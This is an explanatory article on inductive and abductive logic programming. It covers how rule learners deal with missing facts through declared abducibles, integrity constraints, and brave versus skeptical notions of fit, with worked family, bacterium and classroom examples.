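# Learning auditable rules from incomplete data under declared assumptions

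## Rules, examples and missing facts

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that produces if-then rules. The learner receives examples of a relation and facts and rules about the things in those examples, then searches for new rules that separate the positive examples from the negative ones. The field dates from 1991. Muggleton and De Raedt (1994) presented it as a way to overcome two limits of the decision-tree learners of the time, which had a narrow language for describing the world and could make little use of substantial background knowledge.

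People can read a learned rule and dispute any of its conditions. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) describes a 1992 application to drug design. The examples were pairs of drugs in which one was more active than the other, and the background knowledge described their chemical structure. One learned rule ranks drug A above drug B if B has no substituents at two named positions and the substituents at a third position have particular values for properties such as flexibility and polarisability.

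A person can understand a rule without knowing whether the data support it. Most records have gaps, and a learner has to treat each gap in some way, even if only by ignoring it. Two people can agree on every recorded fact and still disagree about a rule because they treat the gaps differently. Researchers in one line of work therefore require a written statement of which facts the learner may assume and which conditions those assumptions must satisfy.

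### Facts, rules and negation as failure

A predicate is a name for a property or a relation, such as male or parent. Applied to named things it gives an atom: male(john) is an atom, and so is parent(john, mary). An atom put forward as true is a fact. A rule has the form "head if body", where the body is a list of conditions that together imply the head. Cropper and Dumančić use this one:

```
happy(A) if lego_builder(A) and enjoys_lego(A)
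```

The capital A is a variable, so the rule means that anyone who builds with Lego for a living and enjoys Lego is happy. Programs in this field usually write ":-" for "if" and a comma for "and". A logic program is a set of such facts and rules. It entails (⊨) an atom if the atom is true in every situation where the whole program is true.

Rule bodies may also contain negative conditions. Logic programs usually treat "not" as negation as failure, which means that "not p" holds whenever the program cannot prove p. Cropper and Dumančić give a two-line example, with the fact "sunny" and the rule "happy if sunny and not weekday". The program cannot prove that it is a weekday, so it concludes "happy". Adding the fact "weekday" removes that conclusion. Logicians call this behaviour non-monotonic because adding knowledge can remove conclusions, which never happens in programs without negation.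 A conclusion that depends on "not" may therefore rest only on the absence of a record.

### The learning task

The standard ILP task has three inputs: background knowledge B, a set E⁺ of positive examples and a set E⁻ of negative examples. The learner looks for a hypothesis H, a set of rules, that satisfies two conditions:

- for every e in E⁺, H ∪ B ⊨ e (H is complete);
- for every e in E⁻, H ∪ B ⊭ e (H is consistent).

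Suppose that alice and bob are Lego builders, claire and dave are estate agents, and alice and claire enjoy Lego. Alice is happy and the other three are not. The hypothesis "Lego builders are happy" entails happy(bob), so it is inconsistent. "Estate agents are happy" does not entail happy(alice), so it is incomplete, and it is also inconsistent because it entails happy(claire) and happy(dave). "Lego builders who enjoy Lego are happy" is both consistent and complete.

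Real examples contain errors, so most systems accept a hypothesis that entails many positive examples and few negative ones. Aleph, a widely known ILP system, by default scores a hypothesis by the number of positive examples it entails minus the number of negative ones. The task has changed little, and *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025) still starts from background knowledge, positive examples and negative examples. *Learning Description Logic Ontologies. Five Approaches. Where Do They Stand?* (2021) points out that infinitely many hypotheses can fit the same examples. Systems then need another basis for choosing among them, usually a restriction on the form of the rules or a preference for short ones.

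### Deduction, induction and abduction

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished three forms of inference by rearranging the three statements of a single argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* sets out the argument with an urn of balls. The rule is that all the balls in this urn are red. The case is that all the balls in this sample come from this urn. The result is that all the balls in this sample are red.

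| Inference | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | rule and case | result |
| Induction | case and result | rule |
| Abduction | rule and result | case |

Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion from true premises. Induction can fail because an urn that yields a red sample may also hold a white ball, and abduction can fail because a red sample may have come from another urn.

In logic programming, induction and abduction share one formal shape. Both add a Δ to a theory T so that T ∪ Δ ⊨ G, where G is an observation. *Integrating Induction and Abduction in Logic Programming* (Lamma, Mello and colleagues, 1997) distinguishes them by what Δ contains, which is atoms in abduction and general rules in induction. Abduction therefore fills in a fact about a particular thing, while induction produces a statement that also applies to things the learner has never seen. The learner in the standard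 ILP task only has to induce. A learner that faces missing facts may have to do both at once, and it can then assume a fact that makes a rule look good when the rule is the only reason to assume that fact.

### Unknown and false

In the Lego example, the original table has "no" in the cell for enjoys_lego(bob), and the translation into facts leaves that atom out of the background knowledge. This is harmless as long as everybody reads an omission as a "no", a convention called the closed-world assumption. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, defined it for databases as assuming that an atom is false if no proof of it exists. Under the open-world assumption, which is the ordinary practice of logic, an atom is true if the database proves it, false if the database proves its negation, and otherwise unknown.

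Imielinski (1999), in a review of *On Closed World Data Bases*, called the two readings equally reasonable. Which one is right depends on how the records were compiled, and the records themselves don't show this. An airline's timetable is a good candidate for the closed reading, because a flight missing from it almost certainly does not exist. The closed reading suits a patient's file poorly, since the patient may have an allergy that nobody wrote down.

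The closed-world assumption can also lead to a contradiction. If a database contains only the statement that david is male or david is female, neither half can be proved, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the statement. Programs restricted to facts and rules with a single positive head avoid this problem, which is one reason ILP could so easily adopt the closed-world assumption as its usual convention.

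### A family with one fact missing

*Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning* (Kakas and Michael, 2020) gives an example with a family of six people, where keeping or rejecting a sensible rule depends on the choice of reading. The example uses abductive concept learning (ACL), a framework for learning from incomplete background knowledge that Kakas and Riguzzi developed in *Abductive concept learning* (2000). The task is to learn the relation father(X, Y), which means that X is the father of Y.

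```
Background knowledge:   parent(john, mary)      male(john)
                        parent(david, steve)
                        parent(kathy, ellen)    female(kathy)

Positive examples:      father(john, mary)      father(david, steve)
Negative examples:      father(kathy, ellen)    father(john, steve)
```

Nothing in the background knowledge gives david's sex. The natural rule is

```
father(X, Y) if parent(X, Y) and male(X)
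```

Under the closed-world assumption, the rule classifies three of the four examples correctly. It derives father(john, mary) but not father(kathy, ellen), because nothing proves male(kathy), or father(john, steve), because nothing proves that john is a parent of steve. But it fails to derive father(david, steve). The parent condition holds, but male(david) has no proof, so under the closed-world assumption david is not male. Since father(david, steve) is a positive example, the rule is incomplete, and a learner that applies the definition strictly must reject it.

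Dropping the second condition does not help. The shorter rule, "every parent is a father", recovers david but also wrongly makes kathy the father of ellen. Aleph's default score, the number of positive examples covered minus the number of negative ones, is 1 for both rules (2 − 1 for the short rule and 1 − 0 for the natural one). No other combination of positive conditions will do better, because every recorded fact about david and steve has an exact counterpart about kathy and ellen, so the second pair meets any such conditions that the first pair meets. Only a rule that memorises the example by naming david or steve could distinguish the two pairs.

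Negation as failure does offer a way out, and it is a bad one:

```
father(X, Y) if parent(X, Y) and not female(X)
```

This rule gets all four examples right. Under the closed-world assumption, though, its second condition means "there is no record that X is female". If a mother, anna, is added without her sex being recorded, the program will conclude that anna is a father. The rule therefore depends on how the records were kept as well as on family relationships. The four examples don't reveal this problem, and the rule looks reasonable to a reader who does not know what "not" means in such a program.

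Switching to the open world removes the false statement about david, so the natural rule no longer contradicts the example. But male(david) is now unknown, so the rule and the background knowledge still do not entail father(david, steve), which the definition of the task requires them to do. To cover the example, the learner must be allowed to assume male(david), which is the abductive step that Kakas and Michael allow. Predicates that the learner may assume in this way are called abducibles.

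### Four kinds of gap

David's sex is a missing fact in the background knowledge. Data can also lack a value in a table, a label, or a whole condition that nobody measured, and each kind of gap affects the learner differently.

Missing information is easiest to notice in a table, where a blank job for alice would show as an empty cell. A set of facts has no empty cells. The atoms male(david) and male(kathy) are both absent from the family data, but the first absence is an oversight and the second is correct. A reader can tell them apart only by knowing that nobody in this family is both male and female, which the data do not state. Translating a table into facts can create this problem, because a "no" and a blank both become an absent atom, and no program can then recover which it was.

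A learner has less to go on when a condition was never measured than it does in the family data, where john's sex is recorded. Kakas and Michael give an example with three tired academics, oli, ale and kr, and a rule that people are sad if they are tired and poor. The observations are that ale and kr are sad and oli is not, but the data don't record whether anyone is poor. Reasoning backwards through the rule, a learner can assume that ale and kr are poor and oli is not. Since ale and kr are lecturers and oli is a student, it can then induce that lecturers are poor. The example shows that abduction can prepare data for induction, but also that the support for the result can be weak. Every value of "poor" came from the rule about sadness, so if that rule is wrong, no measurement in the data will reveal the mistake.

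Missing labels affect the examples rather than the background. Six people form 36 ordered pairs, counting each person paired with themselves, and Kakas and Michael label four of them. *The ACL Learning Framework*, a web page of the ACL project with an earlier version of the same data, labels two more pairs as negative, father(steve, john) and father(steve, katy) in that page's spelling. The ILP definition sets no requirement for unlabelled pairs. A learner that applies the closed-world assumption to its target predicate would instead treat every unlabelled pair as a negative example, and might reject a correct rule because it derives a true but unlabelled fact. This cannot happen with the family data, since all three recorded parent-child pairs are labelled and the natural rule cannot derive any other pair.

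So the natural rule for father depends on one assumption about david, which raises four questions. What may a learner assume, and if it may assume male(david), what stops it from assuming male(kathy)? When the data leave some atoms open, does a rule fit if it works for one way of filling them in, or only if it works for all of them? How should the rules change when a later record, such as one that lists david as female, contradicts an assumption they depend on? And what can an auditor who did not build the system check, given the rule and the declared assumptions?

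## Declaring what may be assumed: abducibles and integrity constraints

In abductive logic programming, the author of a program can permit the assumption male(david) and rule out male(kathy). An abductive logic program has three parts, ⟨P, A, IC⟩:

- P is an ordinary logic program of facts and rules;
- A is a set of abducibles, the predicates whose instances the system may assume;
- IC is a set of integrity constraints, conditions that P and all assumptions together must satisfy.

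For the family, the three parts could be:

```
P    the five recorded facts, and
     father(X, Y) if parent(X, Y) and male(X)
A    male
IC   false if male(X) and female(X)
```

The constraint means that nobody is both male and female. An explanation of an observation G is a set Δ of atoms without variables, all with abducible predicates, that meets two conditions:

- P ∪ Δ ⊨ G;
- P ∪ Δ satisfies IC.

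The set {male(david)} explains father(david, steve). Any explanation of father(kathy, ellen) would have to contain male(kathy), which violates the constraint because P contains female(kathy). father(kathy, ellen) therefore has no explanation, which is correct for a negative example.

*The Role of Abduction in Logic Programming*, a survey by Kakas, Kowalski and Toni, gives two reasons for restricting Δ to declared predicates. The restriction separates abduction from induction, and it prevents the system from explaining one effect by another. In their example, shoes are wet if the grass is wet, and the grass is wet if it rained last night or the sprinkler was on. "The grass is wet" entails that the shoes are wet but leaves the wet grass unexplained. Authors avoid such explanations by choosing abducibles that are not the conclusion of any rule in P.

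The family program does not quite follow this convention, since P already contains the fact male(john). In *Abduction in Well-Founded Semantics and Generalized Stable Models via Tabled Dual Programs*, Alferes, Pereira and Swift (2003) describe the usual remedy, which is to introduce a new predicate. Here that predicate would be assumed_male, with the rule "male(X) if assumed_male(X)", and only assumed_male would be abducible. Recorded and assumed facts then have different names, which also helps anyone who checks the result later.

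### An abductive proof, step by step

*Abductive Logic Programming* gives a simple model of how the bacterium *E. coli* feeds on the sugar lactose. The bacterium needs two enzymes, and it makes each one when the gene that codes for it is active. The genes' activity depends on the levels of glucose and lactose, which nobody has measured.

```
P    feed(lactose) if make(permease) and make(galactosidase)
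     make(E) if code(G, E) and express(G)
     express(lac(X)) if amount(glucose, low) and amount(lactose, high)
     express(lac(X)) if amount(glucose, medium) and amount(lactose, medium)
     code(lac(y), permease)
     code(lac(z), galactosidase)
     temperature(low) if amount(glucose, low)
A    amount
IC   false if amount(S, V1) and amount(S, V2) and V1 ≠ V2
```

The constraint allows each substance only one level. The observation is feed(lactose). The proof procedures that Kakas, Kowalski and Toni survey work backwards from the observation and test each assumption against the constraints as they make it. On this program, such a procedure can run as follows:

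1. The rule for feeding replaces the goal feed(lactose) with two goals, make(permease) and make(galactosidase).
2. The rule for make and the fact code(lac(y), permease) reduce make(permease) to express(lac(y)). The low-glucose rule reduces that to amount(glucose, low) and amount(lactose, high).
3. P contains no fact or rule that concludes an amount, so an ordinary logic program would fail here. Because amount is abducible, the procedure adds amount(glucose, low) to Δ.
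4. Matching this atom against the constraint leaves "false if amount(glucose, V2) and V2 ≠ low". Δ contains no other glucose level, so the assumption passes. The procedure adds amount(lactose, high) in the same way.
5. The goal make(galactosidase) reduces to express(lac(z)). If the procedure tries the medium-level rule for this gene, it has to assume amount(glucose, medium). Glucose would then have two levels, so the procedure rejects this explanation and backtracks.
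6. The low-glucose rule needs only the two atoms that are already in Δ. The proof ends with Δ₁ = {amount(glucose, low), amount(lactose, high)}.

If the procedure uses the medium-level rule for both genes, it finds Δ₂ = {amount(glucose, medium), amount(lactose, medium)}. There are four ways to choose a rule for each gene, and the constraint excludes the two mixed ones. Δ₁ and Δ₂ are both minimal, because removing any atom makes the proof fail. Observing the temperature could help to choose between them, since the program entails temperature(low) under Δ₁ but not under Δ₂.

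A constraint can also add assumptions to an explanation. *The CIFF Proof Procedure for Abductive Logic Programming with Constraints* (Mancarella, Terreni and colleagues, 2009) proves the correctness of a procedure that handles numerical conditions. In one example, the constraint is "if r(Z) then p(Z)" and the query is r(6), where r is abducible. If r(6) is assumed, p(6) must hold, and the program can derive p(6) only if s(T, a) holds for some T below 6. The answer therefore contains r(6), s(T, a) and the condition T < 6.

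### What it means to satisfy a constraint

The definition of an explanation leaves the word "satisfies" open. On the consistency reading, P ∪ Δ must not contradict IC. On the entailment reading, P ∪ Δ must prove IC. A small program from the survey by Kakas, Kowalski and Toni separates the two. With hospital terms in place of their letters, it is:

```
P    tested if test_ordered
     treated if drug_given
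A    test_ordered, drug_given
IC   tested if treated
```

Suppose the observation is that the patient was treated. The set {drug_given} passes under the consistency reading, because the patient may have been tested for a reason the program does not mention. It fails under the entailment reading, because nothing proves that the patient was tested. The larger set {drug_given, test_ordered} passes under both. If the system checked only consistency, an auditor would be wrong to read the constraint as a guarantee that every treated patient has a test on file.

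*Abductive Logic Programming* reports that most versions of the framework use the entailment reading and that the two readings usually agree in practice. They agree whenever P ∪ Δ has a single model, meaning a single assignment of true and false that the semantics allows. In the hospital example, if the rule for "tested" completely defines being tested, the program with {drug_given} has one model, in which the patient was not tested, and both readings reject the explanation.

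Programs with negation can have several models, which creates further options. Caroprese, Trubitsyna and colleagues (2014), in *A Measure of Arbitrariness in Abductive Explanations*, compare four of them, from the strictest to the most permissive:

| Reading | Constraints must hold in | Observation must hold in |
|---|---|---|
| A | every model | every model |
| B | at least one model | every model |
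| C | at least one model | every model that satisfies the constraints |
| D | at least one model | at least one model that satisfies the constraints |

An explanation that is acceptable on one reading is also acceptable on every reading below it. All four readings are equivalent under the usual semantics if the program is stratified, meaning that no predicate depends on its own negation, directly or through other rules. For other programs, Caroprese and colleagues leave the choice of reading to the application.

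### Choosing among explanations

Most systems prefer minimal explanations, but "minimal" can mean more than one thing. An explanation is subset-minimal if no proper subset of it is also an explanation. It is cardinality-minimal if no other explanation has fewer atoms. Caroprese and colleagues compare the two using the example of a security breach at a warehouse. Staff have accounts if they are trained and their clearance is current, and visitors have accounts if the head of IT approved them. Tom and Mary are staff, Dan is a visitor, and the records show that Tom completed his training.

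Blaming Tom for the breach requires two assumptions, that he made the unauthorised access and that his clearance is current. Blaming Dan also requires two, but blaming Mary requires three, because the system must also assume that she was trained. All three explanations are subset-minimal, but only those for Tom and Dan are cardinality-minimal. Mary stops being a preferred suspect only because nobody recorded her training. Counting assumptions therefore favours explanations about people with fuller records, so it is a poor criterion when the records are known to have gaps.

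Both kinds of minimality can also keep explanations about people for whom there is no evidence. For example, any unknown visitor with an approved account would explain the breach. Caroprese and colleagues therefore measure how far the names in an explanation can be replaced while it still works. An unknown visitor's name is arbitrary by this measure, but dan's is not, because the program records him as a visitor. Mary's name is not arbitrary either, because the program records her as staff, so the measure would keep the explanation that names her.

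### Missing values, latent variables and defaults

The system may assume a fact missing from a record only if the author has declared its whole predicate abducible. In the family program, the record contains neither male(david) nor parent(david, mary). The system may assume male(david) because male is abducible, but it treats parent(david, mary) as false because parent is not. CIFF makes this explicit by defining every predicate that has no rules and is not abducible as equivalent to false.

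Systems also differ in how they treat abducible atoms they did not assume. Steve's sex is missing too, but no explanation needs it. Under the generalised stable model semantics, which is common for these programs, male(steve) is then false. In ABDUAL, the system that Alferes and colleagues describe, it remains undefined. An auditor who finds an atom absent from Δ therefore needs to know which convention applies.

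Unlike a latent variable in a statistical model, an abducible has no probability distribution unless somebody adds one. Kakas and colleagues describe Poole's probabilistic Horn abduction, a language that adds probabilities to abducibles. Each constraint lists mutually exclusive abducibles whose probabilities must add up to 1. Under further conditions, including independence between the lists, such a program is equivalent to a Bayesian network. In the original program, which has no probabilities, we can conclude only that Δ₁ and Δ₂ are both possible explanations of the bacterium feeding on lactose. Suppose that glucose is low with probability 0.2 and medium with probability 0.5, and that lactose is high with probability 0.1 and medium with probability 0.4. Δ₁ then has probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and Δ₂ has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Given that the bacterium feeds on lactose, the probability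 of Δ₂ is 0.20 / 0.22, or about 91%.

A default is an assumption that a system makes whenever nothing contradicts it, for example that a particular bird can fly. Kakas and colleagues point out that default reasoning calls for as many assumptions as possible, while diagnosis calls for as few as possible. One of their examples needs both kinds of reasoning. Mary takes a book, and the program predicts that she still has it later by assuming that possession persists. When a new record shows that John has the book, the program withdraws that assumption and assumes that Mary gave it to him. Persistence is a default, while the gift is an ordinary abducible, assumed only because it explains the new record. If a declaration listed both without distinguishing them, it would be unclear whether the program should assume gifts whenever it can.

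### Negation as failure and contraries

Eshghi and Kowalski showed in 1989 that negation as failure is a kind of abduction. The translation described by Kakas and colleagues replaces each condition "not p" with a new abducible predicate, not_p, and adds two constraints: p and not_p cannot both hold, and one of them must hold. The rule "happy if sunny and not weekday" becomes "happy if sunny and not_weekday", and the conclusion "happy" depends on the assumption Δ = {not_weekday}. Adding the fact "weekday" makes this assumption violate the first constraint, so "happy" no longer follows.

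The earlier rule with "not female" led to the mistaken conclusion that anna is a father. The translation lists the assumption behind that conclusion, not_female(anna), which ordinary negation as failure leaves unstated. Declaring male as abducible would not prevent the mistake, because male(anna) also satisfies the constraint. But the system would assume male(anna) only to explain an observation, whereas it must assume not_female(anna) because either female(anna) or not_female(anna) has to hold.

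The sets of assumptions that satisfy both constraints correspond exactly to the program's stable models. A stable model is a set of atoms that the program can derive, without circular support, when every atom outside the set counts as false. Some programs have no stable model. For example, with the rule "p if not p", assuming not_p proves p, and not assuming it leaves neither p nor not_p true. Adding this rule to a large program can leave it without a stable model, even if its other rules don't involve p.

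To avoid this, Dung proposed dropping the constraint that one of the two must hold and instead requiring a set of assumptions to defend itself. A set E attacks Δ if the program together with E proves some p for which Δ contains not_p. Δ is admissible if it is consistent and attacks every set that attacks it. Take the rules "s if not p", "p if not q" and "q if not r". Concluding s requires the assumption not_p, which {not_q} attacks by proving p. Adding not_r defends not_p, because it proves q and so attacks {not_q}. Nothing attacks not_r, because no rule concludes r. The conclusion s therefore rests on the admissible set {not_p, not_r}.

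Assumption-based argumentation extends this idea to assumptions of any kind. A framework consists of a formal language, a set of rules, a set of assumptions and a function that gives each assumption a contrary, a statement that defeats it. One set of assumptions attacks another if it derives the contrary of an assumption in the other. Negation as failure is the special case in which the contrary of not_p is p. In the family example, female(david) can be the contrary of male(david). A record that david is female would then attack the assumption without relying on any assumption, so no counterattack could succeed. In the *E. coli* example, different levels of the same substance can be contraries, so Δ₁ and Δ₂ attack each other. Both are admissible because each counterattacks the other.

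### The cost of finding and checking explanations

A program with n abducible atoms has 2ⁿ candidate sets of assumptions. Two substances with three levels each give six atoms and 64 sets, while twenty such substances give 60 atoms and more than 10¹⁸ sets. Proof procedures avoid examining most of these sets by working backwards from the observation, but complexity results limit how much any procedure can reduce the search in the worst case.

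Eiter and Gottlob published the main results in 1995, for theories without variables. *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) restates them for the general case, where deciding whether an explanation exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Correct answers to problems in NP may be hard to find but are quick to verify, whereas verifying a candidate for a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem can itself be hard. Restricting the question to subset-minimal explanations does not make it easier. An auditor who asks whether a conclusion depends on a particular assumption must decide whether every explanation contains a given atom, which is Π₂ᵖ-complete and about equally hard.

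Horn theories are easier. They consist of facts, rules without negation, and denials of the form "false if ...", so the family and *E. coli* programs both qualify once particular names replace the variables. *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction* (2011) reports that deciding whether an explanation exists is NP-complete for Horn theories, even if the rules contain no cycles. Without denials, and for an observation with no negative part, the problem takes only polynomial time. Extra assumptions then can't violate anything or remove a conclusion, so a program can assume everything in A at once and check whether the observation follows. Denials, such as the constraint that excludes male(kathy), rule out this shortcut and make the search hard.

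In the Horn case, checking an explanation takes less computation than finding one. Given a particular Δ, a program can test in polynomial time whether the observation follows and whether the constraints hold. A system that stores Δ with each conclusion lets an auditor check that explanation directly. Otherwise, the auditor has to repeat the search and may find a different explanation from the one the system used.

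### A causal reading

In *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge*, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2025) give abductive programs a causal interpretation, reading "head if body" as "the body causes the head". In their interpretation, an abducible is an external premise, whose cause lies outside the model, and a constraint records an observation.

Their example is a road beside a field with a sprinkler. It rains if it is cloudy, the sprinkler runs if it is not cloudy, and rain or the sprinkler makes the road wet. "Cloudy" is the only abducible. If somebody observes that the sprinkler is running, the constraint "false if not sprinkler" leaves a single model, in which it is sunny. If somebody switches the sprinkler on by hand, the fact "sprinkler" replaces the rule for the sprinkler. The weather can then be cloudy or sunny, which is correct because switching on a sprinkler does not change the weather.

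Rückschloß and Weitkämper prove that the stable models of an abductive program are exactly the situations in which every true atom has a causal explanation that starts from external premises. They also prove that in stratified programs without constraints, an intervention affects only what lies downstream of it. This can fail in programs that are not stratified. In one of their examples, pests survive if it is hot, surviving pests are in the field if the farmer applies no toxin, and a farmer who is not ecological applies toxin if there are pests. The program has no stable model in which it is hot and the farmer is not ecological, so it wrongly implies that the farmer's habits affect the weather.

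In ordinary abductive programming, declaring a predicate abducible means only that the system may assume its instances. On the causal reading, it also means that nothing in the model causes them, which a domain expert can dispute. But this reading does not suit every program. A man who is a parent is a father by definition, and being male does not cause him to be one. Similarly, the constraint that nobody is both male and female is a general law, not an observation. Before using a learned program to predict the effects of actions, one has to check that its rules describe causes.

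### Who writes the declaration

One objection is that this moves the hard part of the problem to whoever writes A and IC. The survey by Kakas and colleagues gives the objection some support, because it assumes that the class of abducibles is always given. Yet the result depends heavily on that choice. If an author declares father abducible, each positive example can be assumed and the learner needs no rule. If male is not abducible, father(david, steve) has no explanation. If the author forgets the constraint, the system can conclude that kathy is a father.

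The author must also decide where to put each piece of information, because the same knowledge can lead to different conclusions in different parts of the program. In another example from the survey, birds fly unless they are abnormal, birds have beaks, and "bird" is abducible. Suppose the author knows that tweety flies. If this is a fact in P, tweety is a bird with a beak in some models but not in others. If it is a constraint, tweety is a bird with a beak in every model. If it is an observation to explain, the system assumes that tweety is a bird, and the beak follows.

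The choice exists with or without a declaration, but a declaration lets other people inspect it. A program that makes the closed-world assumption also contains a choice about david's sex, but no line in it states that choice. With a declaration, a critic can delete the constraint, run the program again and see that male(kathy) becomes available. This advantage is limited, because the critic can test the constraints that are there but needs knowledge of the subject to find a missing one, and the program gives no sign that anything is missing. The declaration must also define "satisfies", because the hospital program accepts {drug_given} under one definition and rejects it under the other.

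## Fitting the data in some completion or in every completion

A completion assigns true or false to every atom that the data leave unknown. If there are n unknown atoms, there are 2ⁿ completions. The integrity constraints usually exclude some of these, and the remaining ones are admissible. Let D be the recorded data and Dᶜ the same data after completion C has filled the gaps. A hypothesis H fits C if

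- for every e in E⁺, H ∪ Dᶜ ⊨ e;
- for every e in E⁻, H ∪ Dᶜ ⊭ e.

A hypothesis H fits bravely if it fits at least one admissible completion. It fits skeptically if it fits every admissible completion and at least one exists. Without the requirement that one exists, every hypothesis would fit skeptically whenever the data contradict the constraints.

### The four completions of the family data

On the labelled pairs, the rule "father(X, Y) if parent(X, Y) and male(X)" depends on two unknown atoms, male(david) and male(kathy). The data record john's sex, and the program treats parent as complete. That gives four completions:

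| male(david) | male(kathy) | father(david, steve), a positive example | father(kathy, ellen), a negative example | Rule fits | Admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | follows | follows | no | no |
| true | false | follows | does not follow | yes | yes |
| false | true | does not follow | follows | no | no |
| false | false | does not follow | does not follow | no | yes |

The rule fits one of the four completions. The constraint that nobody is both male and female, together with the fact female(kathy), leaves two completions, and the rule fits one of them. With or without the constraint, the rule therefore fits bravely (in some completion) but not skeptically (in every completion).

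A new record or constraint removes completions. A rule can therefore lose a brave fit but not gain one. It can gain a skeptical fit, and it keeps any skeptical fit it already has as long as some completion remains. For example, recording david as male makes the rule fit skeptically, and recording him as female removes even its brave fit.

Abductive concept learning (ACL) combines the two criteria. In *The ACL Learning Framework*, the positive examples need to follow under only some permitted set of assumptions, but no negative example may follow under any permitted set. Without the constraint, the father rule still fits bravely because of the second row of the table, but it fails the ACL definition because a negative example follows if male(kathy) is assumed.

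### Brave induction

Sakama and Inoue (2009), in *Brave induction*, developed a theory of learning from incomplete information in which a hypothesis has to account for the observations in only one model. A model is minimal if no proper subset of its true atoms is also a model. With background knowledge B, hypothesis H and observation O, they compare four frameworks:

| Framework | O must hold in |
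|---|---|
| Explanatory induction | every model of B ∧ H |
| Cautious induction | every minimal model of B ∧ H |
| Brave induction | at least one minimal model of B ∧ H |
| Learning from satisfiability | at least one model of B ∧ H |

The background knowledge B and the hypothesis H must also be consistent with each other. Any solution in one framework is also a solution in those below it. Explanatory induction is the standard task in inductive logic programming (ILP), and it is the same as cautious induction when the observations are plain facts.

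Their main example is a class of 30 students, of whom 20 are European, 7 are Asian and 3 are American. A sensible hypothesis is that every student is European, Asian or American. This is not a solution under explanatory induction, because B ∧ H also has a model in which all 30 are European. It is a solution under brave induction, because one minimal model of B ∧ H matches the class list, and it remains one if a 31st student of unrecorded origin joins. Learning from satisfiability allows far more solutions, since a hypothesis only has to be consistent with B and O. "Nobody is both Asian and American" therefore counts, although it explains nobody's origin.

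Minimal models and completions can differ. If B ∧ H contains only facts and rules with a single positive head, it has one minimal model, and brave and cautious induction coincide. The family program has this form, and its minimal model leaves out male(david), so brave induction rejects the father rule. To treat david's sex as unknown, someone has to add "male(david) or female(david)" to the background knowledge. The program then has two minimal models, corresponding to the two admissible completions, and the rule succeeds in one of them. Brave induction can therefore use a gap in the data only after someone has declared it.

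Under brave induction, a hypothesis can also cover two observations separately without covering them together. In one of Sakama and Inoue's examples, with medical terms in place of their letters, every patient in a trial receives the drug or a placebo, and anna is eligible. The hypothesis "eligible patients join the trial" covers the observation that anna received the drug and, separately, the observation that she received the placebo. It does not cover both together, because no minimal model contains both. A learner that checks observations one at a time can therefore accept a hypothesis that fails on the whole set. Under cautious and explanatory induction, a hypothesis that covers two observations separately always covers them together.

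The weaker, brave criterion can also be harder to check. For theories without variables or negation as failure, Sakama and Inoue prove that deciding whether a given hypothesis is a brave solution is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, while the cautious version is coNP-complete. The brave problem is harder because it requires a minimal model, one that contains no smaller model, that satisfies the observation. A cautious solution can be checked against all models, minimal or not, when the observation consists of facts. In answer set programs, which allow negation as failure, the cautious problem rises to Π₂ᵖ, about as hard as the brave one.

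### Partial interpretations as examples

ILASP is a system that learns programs under the stable model semantics, where stable models are also known as answer sets. Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, describe examples that specify only part of an answer set. Such an example is a partial interpretation, a pair ⟨inc, exc⟩ of sets of atoms without variables. An answer set I extends it if inc ⊆ I and exc ∩ I = ∅. Atoms in neither set may be true or false. The learner receives background knowledge B, a space of permitted rules, and positive and negative examples, and looks for a set H of permitted rules such that

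- at least one answer set of B ∪ H extends each positive example;
- no answer set of B ∪ H extends any negative example.

Law and colleagues illustrate this with three coins that land heads, tails, heads on the first throw and heads, heads, tails on the second. Three facts would explain either throw alone. To cover both, ILASP learns that a coin shows heads if it does not show tails, and tails if it does not show heads. This program has eight answer sets, so it allows six outcomes that nobody has seen, including four in which the first coin shows tails. If the user becomes convinced that the first coin never shows tails, the negative example ⟨{tails(c1)}, ∅⟩ excludes those four. ILASP then adds the fact heads(c1).

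Different positive examples may use different answer sets, which suits repeated throws of a coin but not a single family. The four labelled pairs describe one world, so they belong in one example:

```
inclusions:   father(john, mary), father(david, steve)
exclusions:   father(kathy, ellen), father(john, steve)
```

Suppose the background knowledge makes david either male or female. With the natural rule, the program has two answer sets, and the one in which david is male extends the example. The author can also require a skeptical fit by adding a negative example with no inclusions and the single exclusion father(david, steve). This negative example forbids every answer set that lacks the atom, so the natural rule fails because of the answer set in which david is female.

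Negative examples also make it possible to learn constraints. *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) explains that examples in brave induction can only require that some answer set exist, and that a constraint only removes answer sets. Adding a constraint therefore never helps a purely brave learner cover its examples. Purely cautious learners are also unable to learn some programs, and ILASP was the first system to combine both kinds of reasoning.

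### Too many rules or none

Brave fit is easy to achieve when a rule uses a condition that nobody measured. The family data don't record anyone's height, so the rule "father(X, Y) if parent(X, Y) and tall(X)" depends on three unknown atoms. It fits one of their eight completions, the one in which john and david are tall and kathy is not. No constraint involves height, so the rule fits bravely, as the natural rule does. Any other unmeasured property would work equally well.

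The classroom example has the same weakness. In *Brave Induction Revisited*, Ji adds a teacher to the class and points out that brave induction also accepts "every student is European, Asian, American or a teacher". This hypothesis gives each student four options, so it has 4³⁰ minimal models, about 10¹⁸, of which one matches the class list. Ji proposes rejecting a brave solution if another brave solution's minimal models are a proper subset of its own. This removes the needlessly vague hypothesis about teachers but keeps the original one. The original still has 3³⁰ minimal models, about 2 × 10¹⁴, so we may still learn little from it about any particular student.

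Skeptical fit has the opposite problem. In the family data, no rule that avoids naming individuals fits in every admissible completion. The constraint allows a completion in which david is female and steve and ellen have the same sex. The two parent-child pairs then differ only in their names, so a rule without names can't separate the positive example from the negative one. Ji finds the same in the classroom example, where neither explanatory nor cautious induction has a solution once hypotheses may not name individuals.

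Sakama and Inoue show that when theories have no negation as failure and hypotheses may name individuals, all of these frameworks have a solution whenever B and O are consistent. The learner can use the observation itself as its hypothesis, but this only memorises the examples.

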